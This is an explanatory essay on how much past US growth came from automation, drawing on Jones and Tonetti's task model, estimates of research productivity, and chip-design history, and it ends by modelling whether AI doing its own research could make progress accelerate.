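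In Zeira's model of automation, the fall in the US labour share from 67.8% to 58.4% should have raised long-run growth in output per worker from about 2.0% to 2.3% a year, if TFP had grown by 1.33% a year throughout. Other things could have slowed TFP growth and hidden this gain, but Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that automation itself became less beneficial after 1987. They estimate that displacement was about twice as large as the effect of new tasks, while the productivity gains from new technology were disappointing.

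The labour share is therefore a poor guide to when past automation happened or how much it contributed to growth. It can stay flat during rapid automation if machines improve quickly enough, and it can fall for reasons unrelated to machines. In the workshop example, people kept half of the income as their part of the work shrank, but only because every table still needed them. If machines took over the last of the assembly, the labour share would fall to zero however cheap the machines became. A rise in the capital share far beyond anything in these records could therefore still be a useful warning sign.

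## How much past growth came from automation

The labour share is a poor guide to how much work machines took over, so Jones and Tonetti instead estimate which tasks American firms automated between 1950 and 2023 and combine the result with official productivity figures. They calculate that automation accounts for 87% of the growth in total factor productivity (TFP) over those years on their main measure, but none of it on a narrower definition.

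These figures come from a March 2026 draft that Jones and Tonetti label preliminary. The National Bureau of Economic Research released a newer version, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), on 23 November, in which they appear to have changed at least one important assumption.

### Output as a chain of tasks

Jones and Tonetti treat the output of an industry, or of the whole economy, as a combination of many tasks:

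Y = Z (Σ aᵢ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Yᵢ is the amount of task i done, and aᵢ is the importance of that task. Z stands for improvements that aren't specific to any task, such as better product quality. σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.3.

With an elasticity this low, any task that lags behind the others holds back total output. If there are ten equally important tasks, doubling the output of one raises total output by 3.6%, while halving it cuts total output by 13.5%. If nine of the ten became unlimited and the tenth stayed the same, total output would rise to only 2.7 times its old level.

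Either machines or people can do each task:

Yᵢ = (machine productivity × machines) + (human productivity × workers)

Within a task, machines and workers are perfect substitutes, so a firm uses whichever is cheaper. Suppose a worker earns $30 an hour and fills 10 boxes an hour, so each box costs $3. A machine that rents for $60 an hour and fills 15 boxes an hour costs $4 a box, so the firm keeps the worker. If engineers improve the machine until it fills 20 boxes an hour, a box costs $3 either way, and any further improvement makes the machine cheaper than the worker.

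### Why the switch itself adds nothing

The firm saves nothing at the moment of the switch, because the two costs are equal. If the machine later fills 24 boxes an hour, the cost falls to $2.50, but that gain comes from improving a machine that already does the task. Jones and Tonetti prove that the same holds for the whole economy if costs change smoothly. If automation means only the switch, it contributed nothing to TFP growth.

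How much growth came from automation depends on how many of a machine's later improvements are included. Measuring the contribution of new companies raises the same problem. They contribute very little growth if only each company's first year is counted, but nearly all of it if the count includes all the growth of every company founded since 1900, including Apple and Google.

The result would not hold for a machine that was much cheaper than a worker from the start. The spinning jenny may have been one, since it let a worker spin many threads at once instead of the single thread a wheel allowed. AI could be another if a new system suddenly did a task for a small fraction of what a person costs.

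If the switch adds nothing, TFP growth has only three sources:

TFP growth = other improvements + (capital share × machine improvement) + (labour share × human improvement)

Machine improvement is the average growth in machines' productivity at the tasks they already do, and human improvement is the same for people. Since the two shares add up to one, the equation becomes

TFP growth = baseline growth + capital share × (machine improvement − human improvement)

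Baseline growth is human improvement plus other improvements. It is how fast TFP would grow if machines improved only as fast as people do. The last term, which Jones and Tonetti call the automation effect, is the extra growth that comes from machines doing some of the work and improving faster than people.

### How much faster machines improve

In the American private business sector, TFP grew by 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023, and the capital share averaged 0.35. The equation therefore reads

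1.2 = baseline growth + 0.35 × gap

where the gap is the difference between machine and human improvement in percentage points a year. Many pairs of numbers satisfy this. If baseline growth was 1.2%, the gap was zero and automation did nothing. If baseline growth was zero, the gap was about 3.4 points.

To find out which pair is right, Jones and Tonetti use a side effect of automation. When machines take over some tasks, the same number of workers can concentrate on the rest. Ten workers sharing ten tasks have one worker for each, but if machines take over two tasks, they have 1.25 for each of the remaining eight. This raises measured labour productivity even if no individual has become better at anything.

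Labour's productivity, adjusted for changes in its share of income, grew by 2.3% a year. By Jones and Tonetti's estimate, machines did 33% of tasks in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. The part left to people therefore shrank from 67% to 19%, or by about 1.7% a year, which they call the automation rate. In the model, each 1% fall raises labour's productivity by 1/(1 − σ), or 1.43%. Baseline growth is what remains:

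baseline growth ≤ 2.3 − (1.43 × 1.7) ≈ −0.1

gap ≥ (1.2 + 0.1) ÷ 0.35 ≈ 3.7

The gap is 3.6 points with unrounded inputs. By these figures, the faster improvement of machines accounts for slightly more than all of TFP growth.

The finding that people hardly improved in 73 years excludes gains from better education, because the official statistics already count those as labour input rather than TFP. Jones and Tonetti suspect that a graduate today, without a computer, would not be much better at writing an essay than a graduate of 1950.

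The inequality signs reflect an assumption that firms tend to automate tasks that use at least as much labour as the average remaining task. Jones and Tonetti support this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that what is hard for people is often easy for machines. People evolved to see and balance well, but not to do long calculations. If firms instead automated tasks that took little labour, each automated task would free fewer workers, and the gap could be smaller than 3.6 points.

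In official data, the productivity of American capital fell by about 1% a year under standard growth accounting, as though machines had been getting worse, as the economist Alwyn Young documented in 2025. Automation can explain this fall, because firms spread their capital over more tasks and had less of it for each. This is some independent evidence that a good deal of automation took place, though it does not show how fast it happened.

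### Freezing automation in 1950

Jones and Tonetti then imagine that firms automated nothing more after 1950. Machines, people and everything else keep improving at their historical rates, but machines can do only the third of tasks that they already did. Compared with what actually happened, the economy loses

lost growth = (actual capital share − frozen capital share) × gap

In the frozen economy, machines keep getting better at the same tasks, so firms spend a shrinking share of their money on machines, as the table workshop did with cutting when it became cheaper. By 2023 the capital share is close to zero, compared with 42% in reality. Machines still improve much faster than people, but the tasks they do hardly limit output any more.

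The loss averages 1.0 of the 1.2 percentage points of annual TFP growth, or 87% before rounding. With that loss, TFP would have risen by about 12% over 73 years instead of about 140%.

The table gives the results by sector. The first two rows show what happens if automation is frozen in 1950, and the others if it is frozen in 1987. Growth rates are in percent per year. The baseline figures are maximums, and the gaps and losses are minimums.

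| Sector | TFP growth | Automation rate | Baseline growth | Gap (points) | TFP growth lost in the freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1.2 | 1.7 | −0.1 | 3.6 | 87% |
| Agriculture | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 28% |
| Computers and electronics | 12.8 | 4.2 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 20% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.7 | 2.4 | −0.5 | 5.5 | 57% |
| Retail trade | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 8.5 | 50% |
| Software and publishing | 1.8 | 3.2 | 0.0 | 3.8 | 50% |

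The loss is largest for private business mainly because the freeze begins 37 years earlier than in most of the other rows. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of the two economists' February seminar, attributes "around half" of past growth to automation, which is closer to the results for single industries.

The computer industry grew by far the fastest and also automated the fastest, yet freezing its automation removes only a fifth of its growth. Up to 9 of its 12.8 percentage points of growth could have come from other sources, such as better chip designs. Computing is the past industry that most resembles AI, and its rapid progress may have depended more on improving the product than on automating its manufacture.

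The aggregate result is also in some tension with the idea that automation accelerates growth. The automation rate was fairly stable from 1950 and fell slightly after 2000, while growth stayed near its long-run trend. Even if the 87% figure is right, automation on this scale sustained growth but did not accelerate it.

The freeze also assumes that inventors would have carried on as before, though Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that research would probably have shifted. Firms that could no longer automate more work would have had strong reasons to pay for better methods in the work that people still did, so the true loss might have been smaller. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, makes a similar objection to Jones and Tonetti's model of the future, in which new ideas improve every task according to a fixed pattern. Coey argues that, in practice, companies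 have every incentive to direct research at bottlenecks.

### What infinitely good machines would add

The same model gives a simple formula for the most that better machines can add if they never take on new tasks. Suppose that some group of tasks accounts for a fraction s of total income and becomes infinitely productive. Those tasks then stop limiting output, and their terms drop out of the sum in the production function. What is left of the sum is 1 − s of its old size, so

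new output ÷ old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

The table applies the formula to software, which is about 2% of the American economy, and to cognitive work, which is a third if we assume it earns half of labour's two-thirds share of income. It shows what output would be as a multiple of its old level.

| Elasticity σ | Infinitely productive software (s = 2%) | Infinitely productive cognitive work (s = 1/3) |
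|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.005 | 1.11 |
| 0.3 | 1.009 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.50 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.38 |
| 0.9 | 1.20 | 38 |

Jones and Tonetti report 1.18 for cognitive work at an elasticity of 0.3, but the formula gives 1.19. The 19% gain in Charles Jones's example, where half of the economy's inputs are taken over by AI, matches an elasticity of 0.2.

If a third of the economy became infinitely productive, the gain would be less than about a decade of ordinary growth at low elasticities. At an elasticity of 0.9, the economy would become 38 times as large, and at 1 its size would have no limit. We can therefore learn little about AI from the formula until we know the elasticity fairly well. The formula also describes a one-time gain from a fixed list of tasks, whereas in the historical accounts most growth came from making the list longer.

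When production has weak links, failures reduce output much more than improvements raise it. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, cites Jones and Tonetti's figures for tasks worth 1% of GDP. If those tasks become ten times as productive, output rises by less than 1%, but if they become a tenth as productive, output immediately falls by 68%. Neely's example of a failure is a faulty router at one radio facility in Arkansas, which flooded the American aviation network with data and stopped flights across the country.

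The production function gives the 68% fall when the elasticity, σ, is 0.2, but a fall of only 39% when it is 0.3. Jones and Tonetti therefore seem to have lowered σ again in the newer version, after cutting it from 0.5 to 0.3 between January and March.

### How low is the elasticity?

No one has directly measured σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Economists usually estimate the elasticity between capital and labour, which also reflects the extra tasks that firms automate when machines get cheaper. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat those estimates as an upper limit on σ.

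Besides Young's elasticity estimate of 0.4 to 0.5, Jones and Tonetti cite one of 0.5 to 0.7 by Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval. A literature survey by Sebastian Gechert and colleagues puts the mean at 0.3, the figure Jones and Tonetti cite in March. In their January draft, they cited the same survey in support of a median of about 0.5 and noted that 0.5 is a common choice in models of this kind. The falling income share of computers also suggests an elasticity below one, but is weak evidence of how far below.

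A few estimates are above one, such as Karabarbounis and Neiman's 1.25, which as an upper limit would allow almost any value of σ. The elasticity is also probably higher over decades, the timescale on which growth takes place, than over days. When an airline's computer fails, its staff can do little that morning except use slower manual methods, but over a few years the airline could redesign its work around the missing system.

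The historical results depend on the choice of elasticity, σ. In the March draft, the freeze removes 57% of TFP growth if σ is 0.1, 87% if it is 0.3 and 134% if it is 0.5. The gap rises from 2.2 to 3.6 to 6.2 points. At 0.2, the March data would give a loss between 57% and 87%. Assuming a lower elasticity makes weak links more restrictive in the future, but it also reduces the estimated role of automation in past growth.

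The January draft, which set the elasticity σ at 0.5, reported a gap of at least 5 points in nearly every sector and found that freezing automation removed more than all of TFP growth. A loss above 100% is possible only because baseline growth came out at −0.9% a year, which would mean that human skill and everything else outside the machines had lost almost half of their combined productivity since 1950. That is hard to believe, and a lower elasticity reduces the problem. But overestimating how fast firms automated would have produced the same result, in which case lowering the elasticity would be the wrong correction.

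### Counting tasks with a language model

The automation rate is the most doubtful number in the calculation, because it comes from ChatGPT. For motor vehicles, Jones and Tonetti asked the model to list 100 essential tasks that people could in principle do and that carmakers needed both in 1950 and today, and then to estimate what percentage of each task was automated every ten years from 1957 to 2017. They told it to use reputable empirical sources and averaged the answers, weighting every task equally. They had considered hiring research assistants, but judged that keeping the assistants' methods consistent would be a major undertaking.

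The result depends on how one divides the work into tasks. A list that splits welding and painting into ten tasks and treats management as one will show more automation than a list that does the reverse. A language model's estimate for 1957 is also hard to check, since no statistical office recorded the percentage. The published instructions are evidently still rough, because those for carmakers tell the model to consider what fraction of farms had automated each task. Jones and Tonetti plan to refine the questions and repeat them many times to measure how much the answers vary. In the January draft, they called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results.

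They test this by halving the automation rate. The private business calculation becomes

baseline growth ≤ 2.3 − (1.43 × 0.85) ≈ 1.1

The minimum gap falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, so almost all of TFP growth could be baseline growth. The draft gives no figure for the freeze in this case. But the capital share never rose much above 0.42, so with a gap of 0.1, the smallest possible loss from the freeze is at most 0.04 of the 1.2 points.

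Halving the rate does not require a very different history. If machines did 33% of tasks in 1950 and firms then automated 0.85% of the remaining tasks each year, machines would do about 64% of tasks today, instead of 81% at twice that rate. Careful people could easily differ by that much, depending on what they count as automated.

Because these are minimums, automation could still have contributed much at the halved rate, but the data would no longer show it. The January draft, which set σ at 0.5, was less sensitive to the rate. Halving it still left a gap of 1.2 points and a loss of 45%. The later, lower elasticity made the headline figures more believable but also more dependent on ChatGPT's estimates.

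Automation was probably a major source of American growth after 1950. The fall in measured capital productivity, the history of particular industries and the accounting all support this conclusion, though the figure of 87% is much less certain.

### New work and other estimates

Jones and Tonetti assume a fixed set of tasks, so they leave out the new tasks that Acemoglu and Restrepo consider essential. They interpret most new work as a new way of doing something old. Farmers, for example, have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a tractor guided by satellite. They also point out that when every task is a weak link, adding one can lower output. They tried a version of the model in which new kinds of goods bring new tasks, and say it makes many of the same predictions but is much more complicated.

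By contrast, in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Acemoglu and Restrepo allow for both displacement and new tasks, and infer the pace of each from industry data, without a list of tasks.

Leaving out new tasks could greatly affect the accounting. The calculated gap depends on how quickly workers become concentrated on fewer tasks. If new tasks for people replaced half of those that machines took over, this would happen only about half as fast. The effect would be roughly the same as halving the automation rate, which nearly eliminates the gap.

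New work has been common. David Autor and co-authors find that about 60% of American workers are in occupations that did not exist in 1940, according to *the end of work not yet maybe not ever*, an article from AEI, a Washington think tank. Those occupations would account for more than 85% of net job growth since then. But a new occupation need not consist of new tasks. Someone who designs web pages does some of what a typesetter once did, and Jones and Tonetti would count that as a new procedure rather than a new task. The 60% figure therefore shows that their assumption is strong, but it doesn't measure how many tasks the assumption leaves out.

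Coey also questions the strict division between machine tasks and human tasks, since people often use AI as a partner in a task instead of handing the task over. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a better computer makes a human task more valuable by doing the work around it better, but it does not improve anyone's performance of that task. If better machines also make people more productive at the remaining tasks, some of what looks like human improvement is due to the machines. Coey nevertheless calls the historical exercise "very reasonable" and directs most of these criticisms at the forecasts that Jones and Tonetti derive from it.

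Benjamin Jones and Liu apply a similar model to the same history and find that the productivity of machines at their tasks in American manufacturing has hardly grown since 1960, which is hard to reconcile with a gap of at least 3 points in every sector. Their estimate is not directly comparable, because they hold human productivity constant and assume that automation and better machines are the only sources of growth. But it shows that the measured improvement of machines depends heavily on what else can change in the model.

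Julieta Caunedo and Elisa Keller avoid having to list tasks by assuming that all machines improve at the same rate, which they measure from the falling price of equipment relative to other goods. According to Jones and Tonetti's summary of their work, better machines were the main reason workers left farming and accounted for a third of the movement into services. Prices are firmer evidence than a language model's judgment, but using a single rate hides differences in how fast machines such as computers and cranes improve.

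Automation's effect on where people work, which Caunedo and Keller study, can differ from its effect on productivity growth, which Jones and Tonetti study, even within one industry. In Jones and Tonetti's analysis, freezing automation in 1950 removes only about 28% of farm productivity growth, and better seed and fertiliser could account for much of the rest. Machines may therefore have greatly reduced the number of farm workers while contributing much less to farm productivity growth.

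## Research productivity and earlier automation of research

Most of the automation that Jones and Tonetti measure was in production work such as harvesting and welding, but an intelligence explosion depends on automating research. The fourth premise in the argument from history is that output has fed back into invention before. Testing this premise requires evidence on how much progress extra research effort has produced and how much of that effort machines have supplied.

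### How effort turns into progress

Growth models of the early 1990s implied that an economy with more researchers would grow faster. Charles Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrial countries contradicts this, and changed the model to fit. The central equation is

dA/dt = δ L^a A^(1−b)

where A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. Kremer's general equation for ideas has the same form, with the whole population in place of researchers.

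The exponent a measures how much researchers duplicate one another's work, which Ord calls the stepping-on-toes effect. Doubling the number of researchers doubles their progress if a is 1, but raises it by only 41% if a is 0.5. The exponent b measures how fast ideas get harder to find, which he calls the fishing-out effect. If b is 1, each doubling of technology halves the percentage gain the same team can make in a year.

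Dividing both sides by A gives

growth rate of A = δ L^a / A^b

When b is above zero, the denominator rises as technology improves, so growth slows unless the number of researchers rises too. For growth to stay steady, a times the growth rate of L must equal b times the growth rate of A. Rearranging gives the returns to research effort:

r = a/b = growth rate of technology ÷ growth rate of research effort

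This r is the number of times a technology's efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If effort grows at a steady rate, cumulative effort eventually grows at that rate too, so yearly figures are enough to estimate r. Estimating r also doesn't require knowing a and b separately, which helps because duplication is hard to observe.

The shortcut works only while growth is fairly steady. If a company stopped hiring researchers, its technology would keep improving for a while even though research effort was not growing, so the ratio would be infinite. The ratio therefore overstates r when progress is slowing.

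### Chips, crops, medicine and the whole economy

The best-known estimates come from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. For each field, they calculate research productivity by dividing the growth of a technology by the "effective number of researchers", which is research spending divided by the pay of a college graduate. If research productivity falls as the technology advances, b is above zero.

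The most famous case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The paper adds up the research spending of more than 35 companies. For conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba, it counts only a share of that spending, based on how many of the company's patents concern semiconductors. By 2014, maintaining the same rate of doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

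Chip density doubled about 21.5 times from 1971 to 2014, while research effort rose 18-fold, or about 4.2 doublings. Dividing 21.5 by 4.2 gives an r of about 5. If we ignore duplication by setting a to 1, b is about 0.2.

The table shows several of the fields Bloom and colleagues studied, with figures from their *Online Appendix* (2019). As more people go to college, the average graduate may become less talented. If so, the pay of an equally able researcher has risen faster than average graduate pay. The figures allow for this by adding one percentage point a year to wage growth. The last column is 1/b.

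| Field | Period | Change in research productivity (% a year) | b | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | −5.8 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Semiconductor TFP | 1975–2011 | −4.6 | 0.3 | 3 |
| US farming | 1970–2007 | −2.7 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Corn, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −8.9 | 6.4 | 0.2 |
| Corn, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | −5.2 | 3.8 | 0.3 |
| Wheat, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | −2.3 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
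| Cotton, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | +2.3 | −1.7 | – |
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | −4.1 | 2.5 | 0.4 |

Without the wage adjustment, b for the whole economy is about 3, so r is about a third. Doubling all the research ever done on chips would then multiply density by about 32, while doubling all research in the economy would raise TFP by only 26%.

Data on new drugs give no value for b in the table because they are counts, not percentage improvements. The number of new drugs that American regulators approve each year has shown little trend, although approvals were unusually high in 2014 and 2015. Drug companies' research effort rose ninefold between 1970 and 2014. New drugs per unit of effort fell by a factor of 11 up to 2007, then partly recovered, leaving an overall fall by a factor of five. Counting drugs also gives minor and major treatments equal weight, so for cancer and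 heart disease Bloom and colleagues instead compare the fall in death rates with the number of scientific publications.

With a fixed number of researchers, a technology can accelerate only if b is below zero. Cunningham and colleagues conclude from the same research that traditional industries from farming to semiconductors do not meet this condition. Cotton appears to be an exception, but only if work on pests and weeds is counted as research effort. When that work is excluded, cotton's b is 1.8.

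If the number of researchers stopped growing, the equation implies that growth would halve after 1/(b × initial growth rate) years. That is about 14 years for chips, which improved by 35% a year, and about 28 years for the economy, with TFP growth of 1.2% a year and a b of 3. Growth would halve sooner for chips, even though ideas about chips are much easier to find, because chip researchers use them up much faster.

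Better researchers can make up for a shortage of researchers only for a time. Charles Jones points out in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021) that education gives a one-time increase in a researcher's output. If each year of schooling adds 5%, twenty years multiply output by about 2.7, and further gains require even more schooling. By Jones's rough accounting, US income per person grew by 2% a year after 1950, and population growth contributed only about 0.3 percentage points of that. A rising share of people in research contributed about 0.7 points, and that share cannot rise forever. The steady growth of recent decades therefore depended on a research workforce that grew much faster than the population.

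### What counts as effort, and what counts as progress

The estimated increase in research effort depends on whose spending is counted. A January 2017 draft by Bloom and colleagues estimated that chip research had increased 75-fold, not 18-fold, which would lower r from about 5 to 3.5. According to the blog Nintil, research productivity falls much more steeply when calculated from Intel's spending, which could mean that ideas got harder to find or that Intel got worse at finding them. Bloom and colleagues use an estimate near the middle of their range. The main conclusion about chips holds either way, since even a thousandfold rise in effort would leave r at about 2.

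How to measure progress is more contentious. Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find*, accept that the number of researchers has risen greatly relative to productivity growth, in farming and elsewhere. They dispute that ideas have become harder to find, because the claim depends on defining ideas so that a constant flow of them produces constant percentage growth. An OECD chapter also treats the choice of how to measure progress as central to the dispute.

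Two extra bushels an acre improve a yield of 80 bushels by 2.5% but a yield of 160 by only 1.25%, so a team that added two bushels every year would look less and less productive in percentage terms. In absolute terms, a fixed team's output rises as technology improves if b is below 1 and falls if b is above 1. By this measure, ideas about chips got easier to find, since with a b of 0.2 the same team adds about 74% more transistors a year after each doubling of density. But b is well above 1 for corn, wheat and the whole economy, so even absolute gains got harder to achieve in those cases.

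Percentage growth is the better measure for a feedback loop, because if a technology supplied its own researchers, doubling its efficiency would double their number, whatever level it started from.

A more basic objection is that slow growth need not mean a shortage of ideas. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) distinguish how well research produces ideas from how well ideas produce growth. They match US patents to Census records of all private firms with employees from 1977 to 2021. As in the earlier work, research spending tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat. But patents per dollar of research rose. At the start of the period, a firm that increased its research spending by 10% tended to receive 2.6% more patents. By the 2010s, it tended to receive 4.8% more.

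Patent numbers could rise because firms patent more trivial ideas, so Fort and colleagues ran two checks. Counts that give extra weight to widely cited or breakthrough patents also rose relative to research spending, and the link between a firm's patents and its later growth did not weaken. Something other than the firms' own ideas held growth back, especially after 2002. Fort and colleagues also show why earlier researchers might have missed the rise in patents relative to spending. Among publicly listed companies, ordinary patents per research dollar fell, and manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents dropped from 73% to 12%, so studies confined to either group leave out a growing share of the country's inventions.

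Marginal Revolution's *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025) describes a study of American manufacturers between 1976 and 2018. It found that the return on research rose sharply, but discoveries also became obsolete sooner as rivals overtook them. So firms can keep finding good ideas while the economy gains less from each.

These results weaken the claim that the world is running out of ideas, but they have less effect on the historical value of r, which measures how much progress came with a given amount of effort. That value is the same whether harder problems, faster obsolescence or weaker competition caused the slowdown, but the cause matters for applying it elsewhere. If regulation or market structure held the economy back, an r of one third is too low for a laboratory that faces neither constraint. Fort and colleagues also raise the possibility that firms now learn less from one another's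 ideas, which would itself be a loss of research productivity.

This argument applies least to the figures for chips, because transistors are easier to count than ideas. Chips are also the technology that was used most in its own improvement.

### Research tools before AI

In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches described hybrid corn as the "invention of a method of inventing". Breeders fertilised corn plants with their own pollen for several generations to obtain uniform lines, crossed the lines with one another, and kept the crosses that yielded best in a particular district. A hybrid that suited Iowa would not do well in Alabama, but breeders could repeat the procedure there. American corn yields had barely changed since the 1860s, but in the late 1930s they began a long and fairly steady rise. Hybrids, fertiliser and machinery all contributed to it.

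Progress in corn sped up, but machines had not taken over any research. People still made the crosses, planted the test plots and chose the best plants. A better method let each breeder achieve more without increasing the number of breeders. Corn later became one of the fields in which research productivity fell fastest.

Electronic computers are a clearer case of automation. During the Second World War, people employed by the US Army took about 20 hours to calculate the path of one artillery shell with a desk calculator. ENIAC, an electronic computer completed in 1945, took about 30 seconds, or about 2,400 times as fast. Scientists still had to choose the equations, decide which cases to run and interpret the results. Setting up a new problem on ENIAC could also take days.

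If calculation takes up a fifth of a research project, doing it instantly shortens the project by only a fifth. Computers also made new kinds of research possible, such as numerical weather forecasting, so this arithmetic understates their value. Yet US total factor productivity growth was stable or falling during the decades when the cost of calculation collapsed. Research might have slowed more without computers, but they did not make it accelerate across the economy.

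Biology shows an even larger gap between the speedup of one task and the speedup of a field. Technicians read DNA letters by eye from images of gels until machines took over the reading and later much of the preparation. The US National Human Genome Research Institute estimates that the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $95 million in 2001 to several thousand dollars in 2014. Over roughly the same period, research productivity in new drugs stopped falling and then about doubled. Cheaper sequencing may have helped, but the doubling was far smaller than the more than ten-thousandfold gain in sequencing. People still had to find out what the genes did, choose a target for a drug and test the drug on patients.

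AlphaFold, built by the AI company DeepMind, automated a harder task: predicting the shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. Determining a shape by experiment could take months or years, and laboratories had published about 190,000 shapes over half a century. By 2022 DeepMind had released predictions for more than 200 million proteins. AlphaFold learned from the shapes laboratories had already found, and biologists still run experiments to check important predictions and learn what a protein does in a living cell.

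AlphaFold sped up the single task of finding a protein's probable shape at least a thousandfold. The effect on medicine will take longer to see, because a new drug commonly takes ten years or more to get from the laboratory to approval. AlphaFold also did not improve itself, and its results helped only a little in improving it, because a biologist cannot use a better map of proteins to build a much better AlphaFold.

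### Chips that helped to design chips

Chip design did have such a loop. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, and draughtsmen drew its layout by hand. Over the next two decades, engineers began using software to simulate circuits before building them, then to place the components and route the wires between them, and eventually to turn a written description of what a circuit should do into a circuit design. The largest processors now have more than 100 billion transistors, far more than any team could draw by hand.

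These programs ran on computers, which became faster as chips improved, so each generation of chips helped engineers design the next. People still decided what a chip should do, checked that the design was correct, and worked out how to manufacture smaller parts.

Chips also had the high returns that an explosive feedback loop needs. Suppose they had supplied all the labour in chip research, so that the number of researchers rose in proportion to chip density. Replacing L with a multiple of A in the equation gives

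growth rate of A = constant × A^(a−b)

If r is above one, a is larger than b, and growth speeds up as density rises. With an a of 1, a b of 0.2 and a starting rate of 35% a year, density would become infinite after

1 ÷ (0.8 × 0.35) ≈ 3.6 years

Factories take years to build, so nothing like this could have happened that quickly. But even a much weaker version of the loop should have visibly accelerated the growth of density, which instead stayed at roughly 35% a year for four decades.

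The reason is that people still had to do the research. Between 1971 and 2014, transistor density rose about three-million-fold while research effort rose 18-fold. Better chips did help fund the extra effort, because semiconductor companies sold more and more of them. But the money went largely to hiring engineers, who were in limited supply, and research effort grew by only about 7% a year. Better design software made each engineer more productive, but it automated only part of the job.

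This also means that an r of 5 is probably too high as a measure of how easy chip ideas were to find. Bloom and colleagues' measure of effort counts a computer at its cost in researchers' wages, and takes no account of how much more work a computer could do each year. Some of the progress that the calculation credits to people came from their tools. The effect can be sketched by splitting research input between the two:

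research input = people^(1−s) × A^s

where s is the weight of tools that improve in step with chip density. With an a of 1, growth is steady when

b = s + (1 − s) × (growth of human effort ÷ growth of density)

The last ratio is about 0.19. The table shows what this implies for b, r, and the time a fully closed loop would have taken to reach infinity, starting from a growth rate of 35%.

| Weight of tools, s | b | r | Years to infinity if chips did all the research |
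|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.19 | 5.2 | 3.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.35 | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 1.7 | 7.1 |

Nobody has measured s, and the formula assumes that people and tools can replace each other fairly easily. If tools mattered a great deal, ideas were harder to find than they seemed, and better tools hid much of the difficulty. The steady pace of Moore's law shows that an incomplete loop can run for more than forty years without accelerating, even in a field with very high returns. It does not show that a complete loop would have slowed down, because in this sketch r stays above one for any weight s below one.

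Ord notes that the computer scientists Ray Solomonoff, in 1985, and Hans Moravec, around 2000, wrote down equations in which AI labour speeds up Moore's law, and that these can produce an explosion. The chip industry never tested their assumption, because its software automated drawing, calculating and checking, while people still did the tasks that connected these steps.

Unlike design software, an AI system that could do those remaining tasks would add to L itself. Chan and colleagues note that the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow 100-fold. At the pace of Moore's law, chip density grew that much about every 13 years.

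## When AI does the research on AI

The last premise of the argument from history is that AI research shares the features behind earlier accelerations. Chip-design software is the closest past case, but engineers still had to connect the steps it automated. If AI systems did all AI research, the size of a laboratory's research workforce would depend on its computing power and how efficiently its AI systems used it, rather than on how many people it could hire.

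That workforce could be enormous. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day. In one set of research tests, AI systems generated about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If that is a day's work for one researcher, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. This figure could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, and it assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers would need no more computing power than today's systems. But even a tenth of it would far exceed the thousands of researchers that the leading AI companies employ.

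### Closing the loop

Suppose that AI systems do all the research on AI. Research labour is then

L = C × A

where C is computing power and A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research each unit of computing power can do. Substituting this into the equation for ideas gives

growth rate of A = δ (C × A)^a / A^b = δ C^a A^(a−b)

If the laboratory gets no more computing power, C is constant, and the condition is the same as for chips that did all their own research. Progress accelerates only if the returns to research effort, r = a/b, are above one, which means the gain from extra AI researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

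For example, suppose a laboratory has just doubled the total amount of research it has ever done. If r is 2, efficiency has doubled twice, so the laboratory has four times as many AI researchers and can double its total again in half the time. If r is one half, it has only 41% more researchers, and the next doubling takes 41% longer. The historical r for the whole American economy is about 0.4, and a loop with returns that low would slow down.

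Ord instead uses r for 1 + a − b, the exponent on A in the equation for dA/dt. Both this exponent and a/b have to exceed one for progress to accelerate, but their values can differ widely. For chips, with a = 1 and b = 0.2, a/b is 5 and Ord's exponent is 1.8.

In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for three fields of AI research, measuring research effort by the number of people who had published papers in each field. Chan and colleagues report that the central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The uncertainty is large. Only the estimate for language models has a 90% range entirely above one, from 1.1 to 3.2, and another field's range runs from 0.4 to 2.7. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) also lists an estimate of 0.83 for computer chess.

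From Ho and Whitfill's results, Chan and colleagues calculate how fast progress could accelerate. The averages across the three fields are 1.40 for a and 1.01 for b, so a − b is 0.39. Each doubling of efficiency then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. A tenfold rise in the growth rate takes about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine. If the first takes 4.5 months, the total is

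4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

or about a year and a half. By then, AI would improve in five weeks as much as it now does in a year.

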